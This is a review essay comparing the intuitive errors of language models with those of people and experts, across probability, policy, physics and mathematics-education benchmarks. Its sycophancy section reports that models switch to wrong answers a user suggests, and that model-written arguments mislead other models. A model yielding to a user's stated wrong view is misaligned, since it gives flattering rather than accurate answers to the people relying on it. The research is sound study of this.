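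The effect also appears in professional material. *MedEinst* (2026) tests models on cases that resemble a familiar disease but contain subtle evidence against it. Larger models were not reliably more robust. Gemini 2.5 Pro was better at ordinary diagnosis than less capable models, but it was misled by the familiar pattern more often, at a rate of 60.9%. Human experts fail in a similar way, since the patterns they have learned best are the hardest to set aside.

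But models and people often make different mistakes. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) asked models 100 questions meant to be trivial for people, such as whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, got 80.3%. The models' easiest category, at 95%, was exponential growth, which often misleads people. Tang suggests that the models have seen many such puzzles. Someone who used a model's mistakes to predict people's would wrongly expect people to fail the rental car question and would overlook their trouble with exponential growth.

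### Forty findings about public policy

The policy experiment relies on published evidence rather than proofs. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He collected 40 findings about the effects of policies and similar events, each from at least one peer-reviewed study. Four models answered every question ten times under each of five prompts, for a total of 8,000 trials. Yanjie He classed 21 of the findings as counterintuitive, meaning they contradict what an informed layperson would expect.

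The best-known case is a 1998 study in Israel, which found that lateness rose when daycare centres fined parents for picking up their children late. The usual explanation is that parents had felt morally obliged to be on time, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could pay for. The models got this case right only 39% of the time, although the study is one of the most cited in behavioural economics.

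Yanjie He's main claim is a "chain-of-thought paradox". When the prompt told models to think step by step, they gained 26.7 percentage points on the obvious cases and about half as much, 13.8 points, on the counterintuitive ones. These results are for the harder question format, in which models chose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change. Yanjie He concludes that the models' reasoning only partly overrides a misleading intuition.

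"Paradox" is too strong a word, because reasoning helped in both categories. Accuracy across all five prompts was practically the same in both. The claim rests on the difference between the two improvements (an interaction), which the paper expresses in odds. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so an accuracy of 80% means odds of 4. In the statistical analysis, step-by-step reasoning multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 17.3 on obvious cases and by about 4.8 on counterintuitive ones.

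Odds exaggerate differences in accuracy near 100%. A rise from 97% to 99% triples the odds, and the models reached that range. The published averages imply that step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy from about 73% to 97% on the 18 harder-format questions that were not counterintuitive. Still, the 13-percentage-point difference between the two improvements is too large to dismiss as an effect of the scale.

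Models may also have answered incorrectly because of the question's wording. They had to say what would have happened if the policy had *not* been implemented, which meant reversing the direction of the effect. In the daycare case, the correct answer is "decrease", because there would have been less lateness without the fine. A model could wrongly answer "increase" either by predicting that fines reduce lateness and reversing this properly, or by correctly predicting that fines increase lateness and failing to reverse it. The 39% score therefore does not show that models failed to overcome a misleading intuition.

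The two mistakes can also cancel out. A model that predicts that fines reduce lateness and fails to reverse the direction answers "decrease", which counts as correct. On an obvious case, failing to reverse always produces an error. If step-by-step reasoning mainly prevents this slip, it gives its full benefit on obvious cases but removes some lucky correct answers on counterintuitive ones.

A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose the models believed the right direction in 88% of the counterintuitive cases and in all the others, and that they made no mistake except forgetting to reverse. To match the scores on the other cases, they must have forgotten 27% of the time with the plain question and 3% of the time when reasoning step by step. Their accuracy on the counterintuitive cases would then be

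- 0.88 × 0.73 + 0.12 × 0.27 ≈ 67% with the plain question, and
- 0.88 × 0.97 + 0.12 × 0.03 ≈ 86% with step-by-step reasoning.

The actual scores were 70% and 83.8%. On these assumptions, the slip would account for about half of the difference between the improvements, even if reasoning did not change the strength of the models' intuitions. The harder format had only eight counterintuitive cases, so one or two unusual ones could explain the rest.

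Some of the errors look like slips of this kind. Models got almost a third of the obvious questions wrong. These questions include whether smoking would have gone up without California's tobacco control programme. When the correct answer was "increase", 72% of the wrong answers were "decrease", although most of those cases were not counterintuitive. Asking models directly whether the policy raised or lowered the outcome would show whether these errors are slips.

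The remaining 13 counterintuitive cases used an easier yes-or-no format, and the models answered 98.7% of the questions in that format correctly. But the correct answer was always "no", so a model that answered "no" every time would have scored 100%.

Results for individual models don't suggest a general weakness either. In the harder format, GPT-5.2 got 94.5% on the counterintuitive cases and 94.3% on all cases. Both Claude models did slightly better on the counterintuitive cases than overall. Only GPT-4.1, the weakest of the four, did worse on them, with 43.2% against 51.7% overall.

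The evidence is stronger that models struggle with particular cases. They scored below 40% on both daycare fines and laws allowing people to carry concealed handguns, which the cited study found to increase violent crime. They averaged about 79% on the other six counterintuitive cases in the harder format. A majority vote over ten repetitions barely improved the counterintuitive score, so models tended to repeat the same wrong answers. Researchers disagree about the gun-law finding, as Yanjie He acknowledges.

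More cases would help, and two papers could supply them. *EconCausal* (2025) asks models for the direction of effects reported in economics working papers that later appeared in leading journals. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) tests whether models' errors about such effects lean toward one political side. That test is a useful check on the gun-law case, where a model's wrong answer could reflect the politics of its training text instead of a layperson's intuition. Either set of cases could test expert intuition if economists recorded their expectations before seeing the results.

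### When the user suggests the wrong answer

Experts who consult a model often mention what they expect, and if their intuition is wrong, this can make the model's answer worse. Avena and colleagues measured such sycophancy by adding a note to each counterintuitive problem, beginning "My take" and recommending a wrong answer. They tried three versions:

| What the note contained | Average loss of accuracy |
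|---|---|
| A wrong answer typical of human bias | 11% |
| The same answer with a faulty argument by the researchers | 7% |
| A wrong answer and argument that a model had produced for the same problem | 34% |

These are relative losses, so a loss of 34% would lower a model's accuracy from 0.60 to about 0.40. Every configuration lost accuracy. Chain of thought had helped on the same problems without the note, but it did not clearly protect against the loss.

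Avena and colleagues suspect that arguments written by models persuade other models because they look so much like correct ones. But the third note also recommended a different answer from the first two, which used the mistake that people typically make. Models may have learned to recognise that mistake. The third note used a mistake that a fairly strong model had made, and other models may already have been close to making it. Giving models the third note's answer without its argument would show how much the argument adds.

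*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) uses a stricter measure. The researchers first ask a question neutrally, then suggest a wrong option the model did not choose, and count how often the model switches to it. They found that reasoning reduces sycophancy but can also mask it. *Fragile Thoughts* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) reports that small models lost about 10% of their accuracy on ordinary mathematics problems when sycophantic steps were planted in the reasoning, and larger models lost somewhat less. These losses are close to those from the first two notes and far below 34%.

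The policy experiment also included a misleading prompt, which said that some analysts thought the policy had no meaningful effect. In the harder format, this prompt reduced accuracy from 72% to 34.2% overall, and from 70% to 41.6% on the counterintuitive cases. The models were no better at resisting the suggestion when the correct answer was obvious.

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) advises users to ask their question without attaching an answer. This is especially sensible for experts who want to check an intuition. The result for model-written arguments also matters when one model checks another's work, because a plausible wrong solution may mislead the second model as well as a human reviewer.

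### Newer models

Models have improved quickly on trick questions, as shown most clearly by SimpleBench, a set of 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and misleading wording. Nine people averaged 83.7% on samples of the questions. OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, scored 41.7% on an early SimpleBench leaderboard, and Gemini 3 Pro later reached 76.4%. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* lists Claude Fable at 81.9%. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5%, both above the human average.

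The nine participants answered 25 questions each, so their average has a margin of error of at least five points. The best models therefore perform about as well as the participants. The probability and policy experiments both used older models than these, so the average scores in those experiments probably understate what the best current models can do. It is harder to say whether the newest models would still answer "switch" to the golden sheep question, because avoiding that answer requires departing from one very familiar pattern.

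### Whose intuition the problems test

Avena and colleagues report no human baseline. They call a problem counterintuitive when common reasoning shortcuts tend to lead to a wrong answer, and they judge which problems qualify from the psychological literature and their own experience teaching probability. This is a reasonable way to choose problems for a model, but it does not show how many students or probability theorists would get each one wrong.

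Yanjie He asked three annotators, with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine, to predict the direction of all 40 findings. The economist got 65% right, hardly better than the other two, who each got 63%. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If an intuition is shared widely enough to make errors predictable, people should agree more than that, at least on the counterintuitive cases. Three people are too few to show which findings would surprise most economists.

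One of the probability problems shows why the choice of group matters. Buses pass a stop at random times, ten minutes apart on average, and on any given day there is a 1% chance of a strike. At ten in the morning, someone has waited an hour without seeing a bus. How much longer should they expect to wait? A person trained in probability may answer ten minutes, recognising a standard type of random arrival in which the time already waited does not affect the time remaining. But on a normal day, the probability of an hour without a bus is only about 0.25%, so the chance of a strike has risen to about 80%, and the expected wait is about 11.6 hours.

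Someone who has never studied probability might suspect a strike straight away. A model that answers 696 minutes has avoided a known mistake, but nobody asked the models in either experiment who else would make it. To forecast the experts' error here, a model would have to predict that a probability lecturer may do worse than a commuter.

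## Physics tests of models: misconceptions, principles and altered laws

Unlike the probability and policy experiments, physics tests let us compare a model's errors with people's, because researchers have collected students' wrong answers for decades and built tests around them.

### A test made of misconceptions

The best-known of these tests is the Force Concept Inventory, a set of multiple-choice questions about basic mechanics. *Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) lists 28 misconceptions about force and motion and matches each to the wrong options that suggest it. When Swackhamer interviewed 20 high-school students about their choices, they gave reasons so predictable that it was "as if the students were reciting the results of previous interviews".

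In one item, a heavy truck collides with a small car, and students compare the forces that the two exert on each other. By Newton's third law, the forces are equal. Students who believe that greater mass means greater force can choose an option in which the truck pushes harder or one in which only the truck pushes. Another option matches the belief that obstacles exert no force and merely get in the way. A teacher can therefore tell from a student's wrong answer which idea to work on.

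Conservation of momentum gives the same result. If the truck pushed the car with 50,000 newtons and the car pushed back with only 5,000, the two vehicles together would experience a net force of 45,000 newtons. Their total momentum would then change even though nothing outside was pushing them, which conservation of momentum rules out. The misconception probably survives because it is close to something true. If the truck has ten times the car's mass, equal forces change the car's velocity ten times as fast as the truck's.

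According to Hestenes and colleagues, most physics professors at first find the questions too trivial to be informative, and are then shocked by their own students' scores. After conventional courses, students averaged 63% at Arizona State University and 77% at Harvard. Hestenes interviewed 16 new physics graduate students, and three still did not understand Newton's third law. They corrected their mistakes after he led them to see that unequal forces would make a pair of vehicles accelerate themselves. Only two of the 16 really understood why things float. Some of the others could state Archimedes' principle but did not know that the upward force comes from differences in pressure.

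### From the first ChatGPT to an unseen test

*Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?* (2023) reports that an early version of ChatGPT answered 18 of the inventory's 30 questions correctly and shared some misconceptions with beginners. In *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4*, West (2023) found that GPT-4 came close to expert level, with a few notable exceptions.

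By 2025, the remaining errors were on questions that require an image. Babayeva, Dunlap and colleagues (2025), in *Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI*, gave the English version of the test five times each to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. The models made no mistakes in 190 answers to the 19 questions that can be answered without looking at an image. On the 11 that require one, GPT-4o got 38% right and o1 got 56%. GPT-4o often misread arrows, confused straight paths with curved ones or miscounted dots, even when its reasoning about the physics was sound.

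The inventory is old enough that models may have memorised the answers, but a translation error provides some evidence against this. In several languages, GPT-4o translated "arithmetic sum" as "vector sum" in two of the options for one question, which made a different option correct. When it took the translated test, it chose that option.

A new test protects better against memorisation. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 21 questions about how motion looks from moving, accelerating or falling viewpoints. Neither the questions nor the answers had appeared online when they ran the tests in the winter of 2025–26. Each model answered every question 30 times from a screenshot, and many questions included a hand-drawn picture.

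Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2 73%. GPT-5.2 ran without its reasoning mode, which raised its score to about 86% when the researchers switched it on. First-year physics students at the University of Trento had averaged 62% after being taught the material. All three models were nearly perfect on 11 of the questions, but some did very badly on a few others:

| Subject of the question | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 without reasoning |
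|---|---|---|---|
| A drone's speed as seen from a boat | 93% | 40% | 0% |
| A swinging pendulum in free fall | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Water in a container sliding down a smooth slope | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| The same container on a rough slope | 57% | 33% | 3% |

The pendulum question is counterintuitive for students, since only about 31% got it right. Someone who falls along with the pendulum and its support sees no effect of gravity. Nothing speeds the bob up or slows it down, but the rigid rod keeps it at a fixed distance from the pivot, so it moves in a circle at constant speed. When GPT-5.2 got this wrong, its explanation had the bob moving in a straight line, and it chose the parabola as the closest option. With reasoning on, it answered correctly every time.

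Reasoning helped much less when a model had misread the picture. In one question, a drone flies at right angles to a boat's course. If the drone's speed is v and the boat's is u, the drone's speed as seen from the boat is √(v² + u²), which is greater than v whatever the numbers are. GPT-5.2 answered all 30 times that it was impossible to tell without the numbers. It had misread the drone as flying partly along the boat's direction, which would have made its answer correct. Its score stayed near zero with reasoning on, although about 84% of students got the question right.

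The water questions also combine a picture with physics. A container sliding down a smooth slope accelerates at the same rate that gravity would give the water along the slope, so the water's surface settles parallel to the slope. On a rough slope, friction reduces the acceleration, and the surface is less steep than the slope by an angle whose tangent is the coefficient of friction. Reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score on the smooth slope to 90%, but its score on the rough slope stayed low.

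One of GPT-5.2's errors looks more like an expert's. A question about a body's acceleration depends on the fact that a body doesn't move in a frame of reference fixed to it. The English translation first called this frame "comoving", and GPT-5.2 answered correctly only 3% of the time. After Tufino and colleagues changed the word to "attached", it answered correctly 80% of the time. The model had often interpreted "comoving" in a specialised sense from relativity, in which the frame matches the body's velocity only for an instant. A beginner probably wouldn't know that meaning.

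In the published answers, GPT-5.2's errors also had little in common with students' misconceptions. Without reasoning, it made mistakes on 11 questions. On seven of them, its most common wrong option made up more than 20% of its answers, but was never the students' most common wrong option. On the other four, the model and the students had the same most common wrong option, but it never made up more than 20% of the model's answers.

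The models' wrong answers were also more concentrated on a single option than the students' were, partly because asking one model 30 times is more like questioning one student repeatedly than questioning 30 students. The students took the test in Italian and the models in English, so individual questions can be compared only roughly. Even so, the questions GPT-5.2 did worst on would have been a poor guide to the students' mistakes.

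### Short arguments and long calculations

Questions based on students' misconceptions test whether a model can avoid a tempting wrong answer. *PhySense* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model notices that a constraint argument is available. A physicist should be able to solve each of its 380 problems quickly with a symmetry, a conservation law or a similar principle. The problems range from electric circuits to quantum field theory.

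One problem concerns a square grid of 25 junctions with equal resistors between neighbours. If we number the junctions from 0 to 4 in each direction, the corner (0, 0) is at zero volts, the opposite corner (4, 4) is at a voltage V, and the corner (0, 4) is at V/2. The solver has to say which of these statements are true:

- The junctions (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 0) are each at V/2 (three separate options).
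- The junction (1, 1) is at V/4.
- The junction (3, 3) is at 3V/4.

It helps to measure every voltage from V/2, so that the three fixed corners are at −V/2, +V/2 and 0. Reflecting the grid in the diagonal from (0, 4) to (4, 0) swaps the −V/2 and +V/2 corners. Reversing the sign of every voltage then restores the original set-up. A circuit like this has only one solution, so each junction's voltage u must be the opposite of its mirror image's:

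u(x, y) = −u(4 − y, 4 − x).

A junction on the diagonal is its own mirror image, so u = −u and therefore u = 0. All the junctions on the diagonal, including the three in the list, are therefore at V/2.

The V/4 and 3V/4 options would be correct if the voltage rose evenly from one corner to the other. They are consistent with symmetry, which requires only that the two voltages add up to V. But all the current has to pass through the corners, so the voltage changes fastest near them, and (1, 1) should be above V/4. The actual voltages are about 0.33V and 0.67V. A direct solution involves 22 unknown voltages. Symmetry reduces these to five, because the corner held at V/2 would be at that voltage anyway, which makes the grid symmetric about its other diagonal too.

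Without hints, four reasoning models scored between 0% and 45% on square-grid problems. Three of them had these results on the whole set, where a token is a word or part of a word:

| Model | Problem only | With a hint about the principle | Told to avoid complex calculation | Average tokens, problem only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 8.9% | 11.6% | 10.0% | 8,085 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Thinking) | 28.4% | 29.5% | 24.7% | 17,550 |
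| o4-mini-high | 35.3% | 35.8% | 32.4% | 7,988 |

Xu and colleagues estimate that a physicist's solution takes about 100 tokens. This presumably counts only what a physicist would write down, so it exaggerates the difference in effort between physicists and models. But the models did use long methods. In one problem, the task was to find which of 26 points near a uniformly charged square have an electric field that is equally strong in the x and y directions. By symmetry, these are the seven points where x = y. Gemini 2.5 Pro set up two double integrals and chose two points, one of them wrong.

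The hints hardly helped, possibly because the models were already choosing the right principle and making their mistakes in applying it. They often missed some of a problem's symmetries or assumed ones that weren't there. Many of the professors Singh studied had similar trouble with angular momentum.

The scoring was strict, since a model got no credit unless it chose exactly the right set of options. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably score much higher. Experts are also supposed to find these problems easy, so the results don't show how models would do on problems that experts get wrong.

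### Invented worlds

A model can also go wrong by using a familiar principle where it no longer holds. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) checks for this by changing the laws of physics. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read ten to twelve plain descriptions of events in an imaginary world. They then had to work out the world's rules, restate them precisely, predict what would happen in new situations and review their own work.

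In one world, force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration (F = mv), so a steady push produces a steady speed. Another follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavier things fall faster. In the hardest, "Decay World", every directly measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second, including a pendulum's swing, the temperature of a sealed cup and the radius of an orbit. No friction or other mechanism causes the loss.

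Each model made five attempts at each world. Of the 15 attempts per world, six passed every required step in the F = mv world, six in Aristotle's and none in Decay World. One wrong prediction was enough to fail an attempt, so the individual predictions are more informative. All 60 numerical predictions about Decay World had the right sign, and 37 also had the right size. The other 23 used a ratio from ordinary physics. Most often, the model had treated energy as the quantity that decays.

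A spinning top shows how this produces a wrong number. A top that starts at 10 turns per second and loses 1% of its rate of rotation each second should slow to about 3.7 turns per second after 100 seconds (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). In ordinary physics, its energy is proportional to the square of that rate. If a model assumes that the energy shrinks by 1% a second instead, the rate shrinks by only about 0.5% a second, and the model predicts 6.1 turns per second.

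A trained physicist could easily make the same mistake. Even after accepting that everything in this world shrinks, they might still use the relation between energy and rotation that has worked in every problem they have practised. This is the kind of error we would expect if intuition is a form of recognition.

In 22 of the 30 attempts with a mistake in the rules or predictions, the model reviewed its own work and reported no mistake. According to Kahneman and Klein, people cannot feel which of their intuitions are faulty either.

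The comparison with experts has limits. No physicists took Zhang's test, so nobody knows whether they would make fewer errors. The sign was also easy to get right, because things in Decay World only ever shrink. In the F = mv world, none of the 45 numerical predictions reverted to an ordinary ratio. The errors there came earlier, when Gemini failed to find the new rule in four of its five attempts and went back to F = ma.

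Decay World's rule is also hard to apply consistently. Gravity works as usual there, so the height a ball bounces to should be proportional to the square of its speed as it leaves the floor. Speed and height therefore can't both shrink by 1% a second. A model could reasonably use the ordinary relation to calculate one from the other, so some of the 23 wrong ratios may be defensible.

### Experts re-grade the benchmarks

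Other low scores were mostly due to flaws in the tests. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), professors and graduate researchers examined six widely used physics benchmarks, which did not include PhySense. The problems range from undergraduate exercises to research-level questions, and the audit covered those that have a definite final answer and need no picture.

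Of 308 apparent errors by GPT-5.6-Sol, the experts attributed 194 to faulty questions or answer keys, 95 to the grading software and 19 to the model. In one problem, about the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P, GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6) and the answer key had √6P/18. These are equal, but the software gave the model's answer no credit.

After the experts had corrected the grading and either repaired or removed the faulty questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's scores rose on every benchmark:

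| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The increase on CMT-Benchmark, a set of problems about the theory of solids and other condensed matter, is more convincing than the one on HLE-Physics. On HLE-Physics, the original score corresponds to about 95 correct answers out of 202 and the corrected score to about 91 out of 116. Almost all of that rise comes from removing 86 questions, and nobody knows how the model would have done on sound versions of them. On CMT-Benchmark, the experts repaired 29 questions and removed only one, so the corrected score covers nearly the whole test.

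The audit was also one-sided on the four benchmarks other than CMT-Benchmark and CritPt. On those four, the experts checked only questions on which the software had marked all of GPT-5.6-Sol's attempts wrong, so they would have missed any mistakes in the model's favour. They could also see the model's responses, and a plausible but wrong derivation might have persuaded some of them. But neither problem is likely to explain much of the change on CritPt, where the experts derived their own answers. With those answers and better grading, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 questions they examined, before they repaired any of them.

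The best models can therefore solve most well-posed physics problems in text, including hard ones that specialists wrote. But Ansari and colleagues also set AI agents to work on several open research problems in theoretical physics, and the agents did not fully solve any of them.

### What still misleads the best models

On the corrected benchmarks, GPT-5.6-Sol still failed 45 questions in at least three of four attempts. Sometimes it did the physics correctly and then answered a slightly different question. One problem asked for the sum of three numbers. The model correctly found them to be 48, 16 and 128, but in all four attempts it reported 1/48 + 1/16 + 1/128 instead of 48 + 16 + 128.

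At other times, the model reached a conclusion that fails in a special case. For example, it accepted a claim that a certain system is superconducting, although the question allowed electrons to be unable to hop between sites, which would rule out superconductivity. Three of Singh's professors made the opposite mistake and relied too much on an extreme case.

The errors most like those of an expert came from applying a sound argument outside its conditions. When a shell explodes in mid-air, its centre of mass continues along the path of the intact shell, because the forces between the fragments cancel. So if all the fragments land at the same moment, their mass-weighted average landing position is where the intact shell would have landed. GPT-5.6-Sol used this argument in all four attempts at a problem in which the fragments could land at different times. Once one fragment hits the ground,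 the ground exerts a force on it and the argument no longer holds.

The difference can be large. Suppose a shell is 20 m above the ground and moving horizontally at 10 m/s when it bursts into two equal halves, one thrown upward and the other downward, each at 15 m/s. Both halves keep the forward speed of 10 m/s. With g at 10 m/s² and negligible air resistance, the intact shell would have landed after 2 seconds, 20 m ahead. The lower half lands after 1 second, 10 m ahead, and the upper half after 4 seconds, 40 m ahead. Their average landing position is 25 m ahead.

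The shell problem has the features of a problem that experts predictably get wrong, because it looks like a standard exercise and the familiar shortcut gives a plausible answer. Many physicists might well make the same mistake, but the audit didn't test them on it.

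## Asking models to forecast human errors

It would be easy to ask a model whether physicists also get the exploding shell problem wrong. Education researchers have studied this kind of forecasting for decades, with teachers predicting students' errors.

### How well teachers predict wrong answers

In *Understanding Misconceptions*, Sadler and Sonnert (2016) describe a study they first published in 2013. They gave the same 20 multiple-choice questions about physical science to 181 American middle-school teachers and their 9,556 students. They also asked the teachers to pick the wrong option they thought students would choose most often.

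One question was about what happens to the wax when a candle burns away. The wax turns into invisible gases, but only 17% of students said so, while 59% thought that all of it had melted and dripped into the holder. That option drew 71% of the wrong answers. A question about heated mercury was also hard (62% of students got it wrong), but its most popular wrong option drew only 42% of the wrong answers. Sadler and Sonnert count a misconception as strong if it attracts at least half of the wrong answers, and 12 of the 20 questions had one. A forecast of how hard a question is therefore doesn't show whether students share a strong misconception about it.

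On those 12 questions, the teachers gave the right answer 82.5% of the time but named the most common wrong answer only 42.7% of the time. Guessing among the wrong answers would have given 25% if every question had five options, as the two published examples do. Teachers named the most common wrong answer about half the time when they knew the right answer, but only 11% of the time when they didn't, mostly because they had chosen that wrong answer as the right one themselves.

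Teachers' ability to predict mistakes seems to help students. On the misconception questions, students improved by 0.56 standard deviations over the year if their teacher knew both the answer and the misconception, compared with at most 0.40 otherwise. Chen, Sonnert and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern among 79 biology teachers and 2,749 students. Teachers who can predict mistakes may also be better in other ways, so neither study proves that forecasting caused the larger gains.

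### The expert blind spot

People who know a subject well can misjudge what beginners find hard, which researchers call the expert blind spot. Nathan and Koedinger (2000), in *Teachers' and Researchers' Beliefs About the Development of Algebraic Reasoning*, asked 67 mathematics teachers and 35 education researchers to rank problems by how hard students would find them. Three of the problems were the same sum in different forms, and the answer to each is 2.65. The table shows how many students solved problems of each form in two tests at an urban high school:

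| Form of the problem | First test (76 students) | Second test (171 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Ted multiplies his hourly wage by 6 hours, adds $66 in tips and gets $81.90. What is his wage? | 59% | 60% |
| Starting with some number, I multiply it by 6, add 66 and get 81.90. What did I start with? | 54% | 48% |
| Solve for x: x · 6 + 66 = 81.90 | 37% | 29% |

The students found the equation hardest. But about 77% of the education researchers expected it to be easier than the two versions in words, and the teachers tended to agree. Many students solved Ted's problem without writing an equation, working backwards by subtracting the tips and dividing by the hours.

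More training in mathematics seems to make the blind spot worse. In *Expert Blind Spot*, Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali (2001) report that 39 high-school teachers' rankings of problem types did not correlate with students' results. For 30 middle-school teachers, who had studied less mathematics, the correlation was 0.733, equivalent to ordering 13 of the 15 pairs of problem types correctly. In *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*, a study of 48 trainee teachers, those with more advanced mathematics were more likely to hold the mistaken view.

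The researchers' rankings are also a failure of expert intuition, since most of them made the same mistake about a question in their own field. Nathan and Koedinger point to textbooks as a likely cause, because the textbooks taught equations before story problems and the teachers' rankings closely followed that order. This fits the idea that experts make the same mistakes because they have learned from the same cases. However, only test results could show that the researchers were wrong, because no constraint argument can establish how hard a problem is for teenagers. The researchers were also volunteers from an online discussion group.

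Not every expert has this blind spot, since Donley and Ashcraft's physics professors predicted most of the students' errors.

### Models as judges of difficulty

Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026), in *FoundationalASSIST*, gave models much the same task that Sadler and Sonnert gave teachers. Their data include 1.7 million answers that 5,000 school students gave to mathematics problems, and record which wrong option each student chose. The best of four open-weight models identified the most common wrong answer 47.9% of the time, compared with 35.8% for guessing. The teachers beat chance by a wider margin, but their questions were about science, so the two results do not show whether teachers or models are better at the task.

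The models also predicted too many correct answers. When students had answered correctly, Llama-3.3-70B predicted this 85.4% of the time, but when they had answered wrongly, it predicted this only 12.6% of the time. No model did more than about five percentage points better than a rule that always predicts a correct answer.

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* compared the difficulty estimates of over 20 models with the results of real test-takers on four sets of questions, including the SAT and the US medical licensing exam. The average rank correlation was 0.28, where 1 means the model ranked the questions by difficulty exactly as the test-takers' results did and 0 means the two rankings were unrelated. GPT-4.1 reached 0.44 and the newer GPT-5 only 0.34.

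The models had the correct answers while they estimated, so an inability to solve the questions can't explain the poor estimates. The questions may instead have been too easy for them. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70.4% could be solved by over 90% of the models. Telling a model to answer like a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

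Forecasting human errors requires noticing a tempting wrong step and judging how many people will take it, whereas a good solver gets past that step quickly, ideally without considering it. The teachers' results suggest that a forecaster usually needs the right answer as well. A model therefore has to find the right answer but set it aside when predicting how people will respond.

One way around this is to simulate a whole class. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models play students at four levels of ability and answer 631 questions from a national American mathematics test. They compared the share of simulated students who got each question right with the share of real students who did. The correlations reached 0.75 for fourth-graders, 0.76 for eighth-graders and 0.82 for twelfth-graders, much higher than when they asked a model directly how hard a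 question was.

Acquaye and colleagues report that models with weaker mathematics made better simulated students. This fits the idea that knowledge gets in the way, but weakness can't be the whole explanation. Gemma-3-27b and the smallest Llama model solved similar shares of the questions, 83% and 81%, but their correlations for eighth-graders were 0.72 and 0.44. A small Qwen model that solved 93% reached 0.58. The correlations also cover only the share of students who got each question right, so a simulated class could match a real one perfectly on that measure while making different mistakes.

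### Teaching models to make mistakes

Researchers have also trained models to reproduce particular mistakes. The main obstacle is a lack of data, since few collections of student errors explain what the student was thinking. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make Mistakes*, get around this with a method called MISTAKE, in which a model generates its own examples and then checks them for consistency. Suppose the question asks for the range of the numbers 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10, which is the largest minus the smallest, or 27. The method then works like this:

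1. A model writes three wrong answers that a student might give, such as 17.
2. A second model, the misconception model, suggests an idea that would lead to that answer. For 17, it might be that the range is the largest number in the list.
3. A third model, the student model, receives this idea and the question, with the three wrong answers and the right one as options. It isn't told which answer the idea came from, and it works through the problem as a student with that idea would.
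4. If the student model arrives at 17 again, the misconception and the answer lead to each other, and the example gets extra weight in training.
5. Ross and Andreas train the misconception model and the student model on these examples, use them to generate new ones, and repeat the process for four rounds.

All three start as copies of the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The check in step 4 penalises vague explanations. If the wrong answer is 2 and the suggested misconception is only that the student doesn't subtract the smallest number from the largest, the student model might do something else and get 12. The version that worked best keeps such an example in the training data with ordinary weight, because 12 is still a mistake, and removes an example only if the student model reaches the correct answer. Ross and Andreas also tried removing every inconsistent example, but the results were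 slightly worse.

They tested the method on mathematics questions whose wrong options teachers had written to match particular misconceptions:

| Task | Without MISTAKE | With MISTAKE | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the answer that a student with a given misconception would choose | 40.83% | 44.43% | 9% |
| Working out the misconception behind a wrong answer (score from 0 to 1) | 0.178 | 0.204 | 15% |
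| Writing wrong options that match the teachers' | 22.56% | 37.14% | 64.6% |

The score for the second task depends on where the true misconception ranks in a list ordered by similarity to the model's description. First place earns 1 and third place earns 1/3. For the third task, Ross and Andreas discarded every option that failed the consistency check. The same filter helped larger models without extra training, raising GPT-4.1 from 44.7% to 49%.

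The first gain is small, and the trained model is still not far above the 33% expected from picking one of the three wrong options at random. GPT-4.1 reached 66.3% on this task without MISTAKE, although it could solve 92.4% of the questions. The third result is more impressive, but it measures agreement with the options teachers wrote, not the ones students chose. The teachers in Sadler and Sonnert's study often misjudged which wrong answer students chose most often.

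A mistake can also be consistent without being common. In the wheel problem, reasoning that "more friction wastes more energy" leads people to predict a lower final speed, while reasoning that "the wheel stops slipping sooner" leads them to predict a higher one. Both would probably pass the check, and Singh's professors gave both answers. So a method like MISTAKE could suggest errors that experts might make, but estimating how many would make each one would require other evidence.

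Newer models are much better at following a misconception once they know what it is. In October 2026, *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (Yeltekin) tested 13 models on 60 questions about what short Python programs do, with two questions for each of 30 known misconceptions. One program checks whether a list has any entries, then whether the first entry is 1. If the list is empty, Python stops after the first check. A beginner who thinks Python always carries out both checks would expect an error, because an empty list has no first entry.

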